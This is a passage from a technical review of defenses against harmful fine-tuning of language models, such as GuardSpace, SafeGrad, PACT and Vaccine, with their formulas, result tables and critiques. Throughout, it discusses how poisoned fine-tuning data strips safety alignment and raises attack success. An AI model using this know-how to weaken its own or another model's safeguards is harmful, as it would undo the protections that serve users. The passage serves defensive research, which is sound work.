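| Model and task | Harmful score: original | LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace | Task score: LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
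|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, movie-review sentiment (SST-2) | 4.4% | 48.0% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 94.5% | 93.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, AG News | 4.4% | 17.6% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 4.4% | 56.0% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 23.8% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, dialogue summaries | 4.4% | 50.8% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 48.2% | 47.5% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2 7B, GSM8K | 4.8% | 30.0% | 7.2% | 3.2% | 66.4% | 63.4% | 65.4% |
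| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 2.0% | 50.0% | 4.8% | 2.8% | 69.8% | 74.2% | 70.2% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 10.4% | 60.0% | 19.6% | 12.4% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 9.6% | 74.0% | 21.2% | 12.0% | 66.4% | 69.4% | 73.8% |

GuardSpace kept every model within about three points of its original harmful score. Llama 2's score fell below the original. However, most of the scores are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests about 250 test prompts, so the differences amount to a few answers. When the share of harmful data in the GSM8K training set rose from 0 to 20%, Llama 2's harmful score rose from 8.8% to 60.0% with LoRA but stayed between 1.2% and 3.6% with GuardSpace. This would be expected if the harmful requests mostly involve protected directions, because the adapters would then have little influence on how the model begins its answers to them.

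The task scores are harder to interpret. GuardSpace's adapters start from 128 components, while the LoRA baseline has rank 8, so some of GuardSpace's higher accuracy may come from greater capacity. The GSM8K averages for LoRA, Safe LoRA and AsFT across poison ratios also match those in the AsFT paper to two decimal places, so Zhang and colleagues probably reused those results instead of rerunning the baselines.

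Building the projector took 17 to 25 minutes for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and training then used no more resources than with LoRA. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on movie reviews with GuardSpace did little damage to its general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 46.1% to 45.8%, compared with 42.5% after LoRA.

### The projector provides nearly all the safety

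Zhang and colleagues also tested each part alone. Each cell gives the harmful score, then task accuracy.

| Version | Llama 2, GSM8K | Llama 2, AG News | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 56.0%, 23.8% | 17.6%, 64.7% | 60.0%, 40.6% | 54.8%, 87.1% |
| Special starting point only | 52.0%, 28.6% | 58.8%, 91.7% | 61.6%, 50.8% | 57.6%, 90.2% |
| Projector only | 5.2%, 26.2% | 6.0%, 67.3% | 14.8%, 43.6% | 16.4%, 86.6% |
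| Both | 3.6%, 28.0% | 2.4%, 85.6% | 12.4%, 49.0% | 11.6%, 88.3% |

Without the projector, starting from the supposedly safety-irrelevant components did not preserve safety, and on AG News it left Llama 2 far more harmful than LoRA did. This starting point seems to help mainly by speeding up learning of both the task and the harmful examples. The projector alone kept harmful scores low, but Llama 2 then learned almost nothing about AG News, where it had scored 66.3% before training. The two parts are therefore useful together. The 64.7% for LoRA on AG News is probably an error, since the main results give 84.3% and the 2025 preprint by Zhang and colleagues lists 64.7% as the accuracy before fine-tuning.

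Unlike the tests of ProCon and RefusalGuard, this study includes a random projector as a control. Attack success on HEx-PHI stayed near 100% throughout training with the random projector but near its starting level with the null-space projector, so the choice of directions clearly matters. Strangely, the random projector also did worse than no projector. Without one, attack success stayed low for the first several epochs. The random projector may have damaged the model in some other way, a possibility Zhang and colleagues do not discuss.

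The projector needs a broad enough sample of prompts. With 120 prompts, Llama 2's harmful score after GSM8K training was 24.8%. With 220 it fell to 4.4%, and adding more made little difference. In another test, the researchers built the projector from toxic prompts about gender, race and religion and tested the model on prompts about disability. The harmful score stayed at 0.59%, the same as before fine-tuning, whereas LoRA raised it to 34.4%. This is good evidence that protection extends to new topics, but weaker evidence that it extends to requests in a different form, such as jailbreaks, because both sets of prompts came from the same collection, ToxiGen.

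*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less restrictive method, WSR-Tune. It also finds the input directions that safety examples use, then rewrites each weight matrix so that every column corresponds to one of those directions. In this form, GuardSpace would freeze every entry in the columns it protects, whereas WSR-Tune freezes only the 10% of entries to which the loss on safety examples is most sensitive. WSR-Tune gives no guarantee for any prompt, but the model can still adjust along directions that harmful and harmless prompts share.

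After full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, attack success averaged 20.8% across plain requests and three jailbreaks. Freezing the most sensitive of the original weights lowered it to 9.2%, and WSR-Tune lowered it to 6.9%. Accuracy was 41.2% with full fine-tuning, 40.4% with freezing and 39.0% with WSR-Tune. Most of the reduction in attack success therefore came from freezing sensitive weights, and WSR-Tune's change of coordinates added a little.

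### Correcting the gradient at every step

GuardSpace computes its projector once, before training. SafeGrad, which Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, checks for conflict at every step. It computes one gradient from a batch of the user's data and another from a batch of safety examples. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the two gradients have a negative dot product, a step that improves the task would make safety worse. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part of the task gradient and adds the safety gradient:

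$$g'_{\text{task}}=g_{\text{task}}-\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}},\qquad g_{\text{final}}=g'_{\text{task}}+\rho\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

Suppose the task gradient is (3, −2), the safety gradient is (0, 1) and ρ is 1. Adding them gives (3, −1), and a step against this vector raises the safety loss. SafeGrad first changes the task gradient to (3, 0), so the sum is (3, 1) and the safety loss falls. If the dot product of the two gradients is zero or positive, SafeGrad leaves the task gradient unchanged.

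GuardSpace's projection keeps the outputs on particular inputs unchanged, however far the weights move. SafeGrad recalculates what to protect as the model changes, which avoids relying on an old measurement, but each correction is valid only for a small step. It also protects only the average safety loss, so the loss on individual examples can still rise. For example, if two safety examples have gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 1), their average is (0, 1), and a step against (3, 1) lowers the average loss but raises the loss on the second example. Yi and colleagues also train with AdamW, which rescales each entry of the gradient, so the actual weight change may point in a different direction from the one SafeGrad computed.

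SafeGrad's safety loss measures how far the model's token probabilities on safety examples have moved from those of the original model. This loss and its gradient are zero when training begins, so SafeGrad starts constraining updates only after those probabilities have shifted.

The main test used Gemma 3 4B and movie-review data. As the poison ratio rose from 0.05 to 0.25, the harmful score (the percentage of answers that Llama Guard flagged) rose from 34.9% to 53.8% with LoRA. When the researchers mixed 100 safety examples into the data, the score rose from 3.1% to 37.5%. With SafeGrad and the same number of safety examples, it rose only from 3.3% to 4.2%. SafeGrad's accuracy averaged 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for LoRA. Its average harmful score was also below 6% on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

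With ten safety examples, SafeGrad had a harmful score of 4.6%, compared with 31.5% for an ordinary loss that teaches the model to write refusals. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) suggests a possible reason why so few examples are enough. Safety gradients are concentrated in a few directions, so one example can capture much of what a larger batch would. SafeGrad needed nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as LoRA, mostly because it also has to run the original model.

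It is less clear how much of the protection comes from the projection. Yi and colleagues measured these cosines between the two gradients:

| Poison ratio | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Even on purely harmful data, the conflicting part makes up only 2.6% of the task gradient's squared length. If SafeGrad added the task and safety gradients with ρ = 1 and without projecting, the safety loss would still fall unless the task gradient was more than six times as long as the safety gradient. That could well happen early in training, when the safety gradient is tiny. But the results lack the natural comparison, a run with the same safety loss and no projection. The distillation runs by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a similar loss without projection and kept attack success near its original level.

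On benign data, the average cosine was slightly positive, so the projection had little to remove. The reported harmful scores start at a poison ratio of 0.05, so they don't show how well SafeGrad protects a user whose data is entirely harmless. *NeuronGuard* (2026) varies the method by randomly choosing which of two conflicting gradients to correct, so that the same objective's gradient isn't corrected every time.

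### A weighted penalty for guard classifiers

Fine-tuning can also damage guard classifiers, which are models that screen requests before another model sees them. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, a 2026 symposium paper, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 Alpaca examples. To protect them, the researchers propose Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization (FW-SSR). Like RefusalGuard, it penalizes movement inside a subspace of the hidden states, but it gives some directions more weight than others:

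$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_t\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{\ell}\left\|\hat F_\ell\odot U_\ell^\top\big(h_\ell(x)-h_{\ell,\text{original}}(x)\big)\right\|^2$$

U contains 32 directions from each selected layer, F̂ contains their weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. For two directions with weights 1.8 and 0.2, a drift of 1 along each gives a penalty of 1.8² + 0.2² = 3.28, nearly all of it from the first direction. FW-SSR computes the penalty on safety prompts and raises λ when the task gradient conflicts with the penalty's gradient. SafeGrad instead changes the task gradient in response to a similar conflict.

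Hossain and colleagues weight each direction by the average squared activation along it, which is not Fisher information in the usual sense. A direction can therefore get a large weight just because the model uses it heavily. The adaptive λ probably had little effect, because training takes only about 190 updates with their settings. If λ changes every 20 updates, it can move from its starting value of 0.1 only to between 0.08 and 0.125.

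They judged each model's answers to 20 harmful prompts by keywords. An unclear answer neither refuses nor complies.

| Guard model | Refused: original | Fine-tuned | With FW-SSR | Unclear: original | Fine-tuned | With FW-SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 75% | 15% | 100% | 20% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% | 65% | 90% | 80% |

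Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% after benign fine-tuning, and the penalty brought it back to 75% (15 of 20 prompts). Without the penalty, the fine-tuned model gave only unclear answers and did not help with harmful requests. Its hidden states no longer separated harmful from harmless prompts, so it had stopped working as a classifier. With the penalty, the distance between the two groups in the last layer returned to 93% of its original value.

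Refusal keywords are a poor test for guard models, which label requests. By this measure, the original LlamaGuard refused only 5% of the harmful prompts, and fine-tuning appeared to improve it. A larger test of WildGuard, with LlamaGuard as the judge, is more informative. Attack success rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning without the penalty, but fell to 3.6% with it. WildGuard's drift inside the protected subspace was almost the same without the penalty (17.21) as with it (17.17), so reduced drift can't easily explain the improvement.

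Hossain and colleagues don't report how often the repaired guards blocked harmless requests or whether the guards still learned the new task. They also don't compare FW-SSR with an equally weighted penalty, so the results don't show that the weighting helps.

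## Whether safety occupies a subspace of its own

Protecting an anchor interferes little with learning new tasks if that learning uses different directions from those that matter for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a separation in both weights and activations and found none. If they are right, a projection that blocks harmful learning will also block useful learning.

### Keeping or removing the alignment part of an update

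They studied Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. From each alignment update V they took the k strongest output directions, U_k, and used them to split later fine-tuning updates:

$$P_k=U_kU_k^\top,\qquad \Delta W=P_k\Delta W+(I-P_k)\Delta W$$

Because this projector drops V's weak directions, it doesn't reduce to the identity when V has full rank, as Safe LoRA's exact projector does.

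In the first experiment, they trained each aligned model on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. One control used k randomly chosen directions of V, and another used the k strongest directions of a random matrix. All three subspaces kept about the same share of an update's squared length, so differences in behavior should come from the update's direction, not its size.

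The table shows the results with a quarter of the directions kept. Accuracy is the GSM8K score after math training. Harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's average rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, after training on harmful data.

| Model | Accuracy: before | Full update | Alignment part | Random part | Harmfulness: before | Full update | Alignment part | Random part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 36% | 21% | 17% | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
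| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% | 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest alignment directions amplify whatever the model is learning, useful or harmful. The harmfulness scores support this in all five models, since keeping the alignment part of a harmful update left each model more harmful than keeping a random part of similar size. The accuracy scores support it mainly in the two smallest models, because the alignment and random parts differ by only one point in the others. The harmfulness result casts doubt on the assumption in Safe LoRA and AsFT that movement inside the alignment subspace is safe.

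In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model on data that was 80% math and 20% harmful, then tried to reduce its harmfulness by removing the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Removing the strongest alignment directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, so a defender would gain nothing by targeting the alignment directions.

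The table captions for this experiment imply that the alignment part was kept, and the scores rise with the number of directions, so the tables probably show that version. If so, models that kept the strongest half of the directions retained on average 37% of the accuracy gain and 38% of the added harmfulness. The balance varied between models, with Llama 2 7B retaining 50% of the gain and 31% of the added harmfulness, and Qwen2.5 7B retaining 14% and 45%.

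In the two Qwen models tested, projection did not damage general knowledge or cause many refusals of harmless requests. The pattern also held with projection applied one layer at a time, and in a model aligned with a different training method.

They also repeated the experiments with a subspace taken from safety training alone, which they obtained by fine-tuning base models on safe answers. These results are less informative because the training barely worked. It lowered Llama 2's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned model scores 1.74. The directions of this update may therefore have little to do with what makes Meta's model safe.

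### Overlap between updates and between activations

A safety subspace might still exist outside the strongest alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of useful, harmful and alignment updates. For two updates with perpendicular main directions Q_A and Q_B, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\|Q_A^\top Q_B\|_F^2}{\min(k_A,k_B)}$$

where k_A and k_B are the numbers of directions. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. Two random 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.10.

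Alignment and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap strongly if they share a safety subspace. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. The useful and harmful updates overlapped more, perhaps partly because both came from short training runs that started from the same aligned weights. That can't explain the result in models trained only on safe answers, where the safety update overlapped more with the useful update than with the harmful one. But the measure covers only the strongest directions, and a safety subspace of a few dimensions would hardly affect it.

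Work on individual weights gives similar evidence. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) used published methods to locate the weights or neurons responsible for safety, repeating each search with ten datasets. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 62% of the neurons selected by any search were selected by all ten. This overlap fell to 16% after the researchers excluded neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests. The measure is strict, because a neuron missed by just one search doesn't count as shared. Even 16% is far more than ten random selections would share, so a small core of neurons may be stable across datasets.

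To study activations, Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 math prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models. The hidden states for math sometimes overlapped more with those for one harmful set than the two harmful sets did with each other. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable, but subspace overlap can't show that. Suppose harmful requests produce the hidden states (5, 1) and (5, −1), and harmless ones produce (3, 1) and (3, −1). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, yet the first coordinate separates the two groups.

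Real models show gaps between their representations of harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues trained linear classifiers that could distinguish the two even after fine-tuning. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that safety training pushes safe and unsafe inputs into separate clusters. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) measured clear gaps between the average hidden states of harmful and benign prompts in three recent models.

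Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding or removing a direction can control refusal in a given model. They dispute the stronger assumption, which they attribute to Safe LoRA and similar methods, that a stable subspace encodes safety alone and can be edited without affecting anything else. The results of *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) are consistent with both positions. Steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change a behavior, can weaken refusals as a side effect. The study found that each vector contained a direction that caused this damage and could be removed. But the directions for three behaviors had cosine similarities of only 0.24 to 0.84, and removing their average from a fourth vector did not fully restore safety, so each vector needed its own correction.

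### Refusal training that leaves other abilities intact

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that safety occupies a subspace of its own. They trained chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers and no general data. LoRA training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Qwen2.5 7B from 40.1% to 7.8%, while the model's score on a math test fell only from 71.2% to 70.2%. Full fine-tuning on the same data nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks but lowered the math score to 60.4%.

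To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of each weight update with those of the original weight matrix, and recorded the largest cosine between the two sets. In the matrices where this cosine was highest, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA places safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the model's existing abilities.

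Low similarity may be due more to LoRA than to safety, however. A LoRA update BA can respond only to input directions in A, which normally starts with random values. If all the directions were random, the largest of the thousands of cosines in such a comparison would be only about 0.06. But LoRA updates for finance and code had higher similarity than the safety update, so the training data matters too.

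These results are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues. Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the strongest directions of the original weights, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues compared it with updates that teach new tasks. Refusal training could avoid the directions a model already relies on and still share directions with whatever the model learns next. Adding safety without damaging math ability is also a different problem from preserving safety while the model learns math.

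### Why constraints can work without a separate subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues project updates after training, whereas ProCon, AsFT and GuardSpace constrain them during training. The timing matters because a model can often learn a task in more than one way. Suppose a task requires two weight changes, a and b, to add up to 2, and only a affects safety. Ordinary training might reach (1, 1). Setting a to zero afterward leaves (0, 1), which loses half of the learning. Training with a fixed at zero can reach (0, 2) and learn the whole task. Useful and harmful learning can therefore overlap in a finished update even when a constraint during training could have kept them separate. The constraint fails if the model can't learn the task with a at zero, or if b also affects safety.

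The anchors also differ. Du and colleagues constrain hidden states along a refusal direction, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not test. Refusal cones also come from activations.

Kim and colleagues reply that separation depends partly on the choice of coordinates. When they selected the 10% of weights most important for safety, the input directions those weights protect carried 32.1% of the activity on new safety examples and 28.7% on math problems, a ratio of 1.12. After they rewrote the weights in coordinates based on safety examples, the ratio rose to 1.48. This change makes safety easier to target, but the protected directions still carry more than a third of the activity on math, and Kim and colleagues don't claim complete separation.

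A constraint can preserve safety by making fine-tuning change the model less, even if safety has no subspace of its own. Safe LoRA and AsFT may partly work this way. When Kim and colleagues reran AsFT on Llama 2 7B with GSM8K, attack success was 5.3%, compared with 20.8% after full fine-tuning, but accuracy was only 19.7%, compared with 41.2%. Ponkshe and colleagues measured 20% accuracy for this model before any math training, so AsFT may have preserved its safety largely by preventing it from learning.

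### Separating the size of a change from its direction

Several findings suggest that the size of a fine-tuning update matters as well as its direction. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rises with the learning rate and then levels off, and suggests a lower rate as a simple defense. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compared random benign examples with those whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The low-conflict examples did less damage, but refusals still eroded, so selecting examples by gradient direction was not enough.

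The direction of a weight change matters as well as its size. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. In Mou and colleagues' refusal training, LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, yet it shifted hidden states less on benign prompts and more on jailbreaks.

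Tracking drift along one direction can't show whether safety occupies a subspace of its own. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through benign fine-tuning. Early in training, the model's weights moved quickly along a "danger" direction as its safety score fell from 5.0 to 4.0. But the total change in the weights also grows during training, so the fall could reflect either movement along that direction or the total change.

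Harmful learning also doesn't depend on a few particular input directions. *Safety Anchor* (2026) restricted harmful fine-tuning to rank-one updates that responded to a single random input direction, and the model relearned harmful behavior in every trial. The paper infers that harmful directions exist throughout the weights. However, the output direction was still trainable, so all the updates might have pushed hidden states along the same refusal direction.

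A fair test of whether direction matters would compare updates of equal length. Suppose an update is (3, 4) and a projection keeps (3, 0), which has length 3. Shrinking the whole update to 60% gives (1.8, 2.4), also of length 3. If both versions are equally safe and perform the task equally well, the projection's choice of direction adds nothing. A random projection scaled to the same length would be a second control. For AsFT, a plain penalty on ‖ΔW‖² would be a fair comparison only if the final updates were equally long.

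*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) includes controls for direction in a related setting, where a model learns from its own judgments of its answers and an attacker interferes. On a measure where higher is better, a projection defense scored 81.7%, compared with 67.3% for normalized updates and 66.2% for random projections matched in size, so direction clearly mattered in that setting. A similar result for fine-tuning would be strong evidence for the methods that rely on an anchor.

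When a method protects directions in activations, the control directions must also be ones the model uses as heavily. A random subspace with the right number of dimensions carries very little of a model's activity, so removing it may have no effect for that reason alone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own random control, and GuardSpace's random projector has the same problem. A projector built from ordinary prompts would be a better control. If it preserved refusals equally well, GuardSpace would be protecting heavily used directions in general and not safety in particular.

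### Protecting the words of a refusal

Another option is to constrain the model's output and leave its internal directions free. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposed limiting how much fine-tuning can change the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead protect particular tokens throughout the answer. Their method, PACT, does not require safety to have its own subspace.

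PACT first finds the tokens that alignment made more likely in answers to harmful requests. For each token v, it averages the difference between the aligned and base models' probabilities over many requests x and answer positions t:

$$d(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})-p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here y₍<t₎ is the answer so far. The safety tokens are the 50 tokens with the highest values. They include "cannot" and "assistant", but also common words such as "I" and "or". Making these tokens more likely in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model could still refuse using other words.

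During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t\,\|\,p_t\big)\right],\qquad q_t(v)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,d(v)$$

Both distributions cover only the safety tokens. The target q comes from the original aligned model, p_ref, and p comes from the model in training. PACT weights the original probabilities by d(v) rather than simply preserving them. If two tokens are equally likely in the original model but have weights of 0.3 and 0.1, their targets are 75% and 25%. The penalty pushes the model toward the tokens that alignment favored most, which may be why some models ended up safer than they began.

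Harmful training examples create the same difficulty as in ProCon, because a compliant answer in the context makes the original model less likely to refuse. PACT therefore runs the original model twice, with and without the user's request, and mixes the two predictions. The formula gives the prediction without the request a weight between about 27% and 73% early in the answer, and this weight decreases later.

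Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. After training on AG News, attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 95.0% with ordinary LoRA and 13.5% with PACT. Accuracy was 89.9% with LoRA and 89.1% with PACT. After training on GSM8K, attack success was 94.5% with LoRA and 29.5% with PACT, and accuracy was 81.7% and 80.9%, respectively. When the AG News data contained no harmful examples, ordinary LoRA hardly weakened safety, and PACT lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

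They also added the parts of PACT one at a time on the poisoned AG News data:

| Constraint | Attack success on HarmBench | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on all tokens | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| Safety tokens only | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| Weights added | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Predictions without the request added | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| Fading added (full PACT) | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Limiting the penalty to safety tokens lowered attack success by only four points. The largest drop came from adding the predictions made without the request, which could also be combined with a penalty on all tokens. Wang and colleagues did not test that combination, so it is unclear how much of PACT's benefit comes from its choice of tokens. They also did not measure refusals of harmless requests, an important omission because PACT makes the words of a refusal more likely.

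## Hardening the model before fine-tuning begins

PACT and the other constraints described so far act during or after fine-tuning. A developer can instead harden the model in advance, either by changing the safety training or by editing the finished weights. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) proposed an early method that changes the safety training.

### The drift Vaccine is meant to withstand

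Huang and colleagues took the base version of Llama 2 7B, trained it on harmful prompts with safe answers, and then fine-tuned it on movie-review sentiment (SST-2) mixed with harmful examples. They ran the same safety data through the model before and after fine-tuning and measured how far the output e of each attention layer had moved:

$$\text{drift}=\left\|e_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-e_{\text{aligned}}(x)\right\|$$

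When fine-tuning changes a model's weights, a layer's output on a safety example can shift even if that example never appears in the fine-tuning data. This shift is called harmful embedding drift. It includes movement in every direction, whereas ProCon tracks only movement along the refusal direction.

Both the drift and the model's loss on the safe answers grew with the poison ratio. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the drift breaks the alignment. One of their own results complicates this explanation, because models that had never had safety training drifted less than aligned ones but gave more harmful answers once the data contained harmful examples. These models had little safety to lose, so the size of the drift matters only in relation to what the model had learned before.

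### Training against the worst disturbance

Vaccine adds a disturbance ε to the hidden states during safety training and teaches the model to give the safe answer anyway:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i;\,w,\epsilon),\qquad \epsilon=(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_L)$$

Here x is a harmful prompt, y its safe answer, w the model's weights, and ε_l the disturbance at layer l. The inner maximization finds the disturbance that makes the safe answers least likely, within a total budget ρ. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep those answers likely under that disturbance.

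Finding the exact maximum at every step would take too long, so Vaccine uses a first-order approximation. If g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at layer l, a small disturbance raises the loss by about the sum of the products ε_l · g_l. For a fixed total length, this sum is largest when the disturbance points along the gradient:

$$\epsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{g_l}{\sqrt{\|g_1\|^2+\dots+\|g_L\|^2}}$$

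Suppose a model has two layers whose gradients have norms 3 and 4, giving a joint norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. If the joint norm of the disturbances is limited to ρ = 2, their lengths are 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and 2 × 4/5 = 1.6, which together reach the limit, since √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2. The predicted rise in the loss is 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10, compared with 2 × 4 = 8 if only the layer with the larger gradient is disturbed. The approximation gets worse as ρ grows, partly because a disturbance in an early layer also changes what later layers receive.

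Each training step therefore needs two forward-backward passes. The first computes the gradients g_l on the undisturbed model. The second adds the disturbances to the hidden states, and its gradient updates the weights. Users later run and fine-tune the model as usual, without the disturbances.

Vaccine uses no fixed direction and instead recomputes the worst direction from each batch of safety data. That direction presumably points away from refusal, but Huang and colleagues don't compare it with a refusal direction. Their comparison with random noise shows that the direction of the disturbance clearly matters. With a budget of 2, Vaccine gave a harmful score of 49.0% and a task accuracy of 93.6%, while one setting of the random noise gave 56.0% and 73.8%. Stronger noise lowered the harmful score to 16.6%, but accuracy fell to 46.6%, which is worse than guessing between positive and negative.

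### What Vaccine gained

In the main test, users fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 SST-2 examples with varying shares of harmful data. The harmful score is again the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Poison ratio | Harmful score: standard alignment | Vaccine | Accuracy: standard alignment | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6% | 42.4% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 42.2% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| 0.05 | 52.6% | 42.8% | 94.8% | 93.0% |
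| 0.10 | 55.2% | 48.2% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.20 | 60.0% | 56.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

In one set of tests, Vaccine lowered the harmful score by up to 9.8 points and accuracy by at most 1.8. Both effects were sometimes larger in other tests. After fine-tuning on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the harmful score was 54.0% with Vaccine and 67.8% without it. With only 500 SST-2 examples, Vaccine lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The harmful score fell less on GSM8K, from 68.4% to 65.0%. The two other models tested, OPT 2.7B and Vicuna 7B, gained about six points on SST-2.

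The harmful scores are high throughout because the safety training was weak. The hardened model scored 43.8% even before any user fine-tuning. At poison ratios up to 0.05, Vaccine kept the model about as safe as it had been before fine-tuning.

Raising the budget ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4% to 44.2% and accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. With ρ = 1, the loss on the safety data at the end of fine-tuning was 0.0075, compared with 0.0437 for ρ = 0.01, but the harmful score was 54.4% in both cases. A model can evidently retain the safe answers it was trained on without becoming safer on new requests.

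Vaccine reduced the drift it targets. With standard alignment, drift accelerated after about 1,000 fine-tuning steps, and the loss on the safe answers began to rise at about step 1,500. The hardened model drifted less, and its loss stayed low.

The two passes roughly doubled the time per training step for Llama 2 7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, and added about 0.1 GB to the 38.5 GB of memory. A faster version disturbs the hidden states only once every 100 steps. It took 2% more time than standard alignment and had a harmful score of 51.0%, compared with 50.4% for full Vaccine and 59.2% for standard alignment.

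The faster version also gives a reason to doubt small differences in these tests. With 2,000 safety examples, a batch size of 5 and 50 passes over the data, training takes 20,000 steps. A disturbance once every 10,000 steps would affect only about two steps, yet the harmful score was six points below standard alignment. Two steps are unlikely to harden a model that much. The score for standard alignment also ranged from 55.2% to 59.2% in what seem to be runs of the same setup, so part of Vaccine's advantage could be chance.

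### T-Vaccine: disturbing fewer layers

*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reduced the harmful score from 23.8% to 14.6% by perturbing only about the first 20 of Llama 2's 32 layers instead of all of them. The last ten layers had small gradients on harmful answers, which suggested that layers could be chosen by gradient size without trying every combination.

Their method, T-Vaccine, periodically measures the gradient norm s_l of each layer on a batch of harmful answers and turns the norms into sampling probabilities:

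$$p_l=\frac{s_l}{\sum_k s_k}$$

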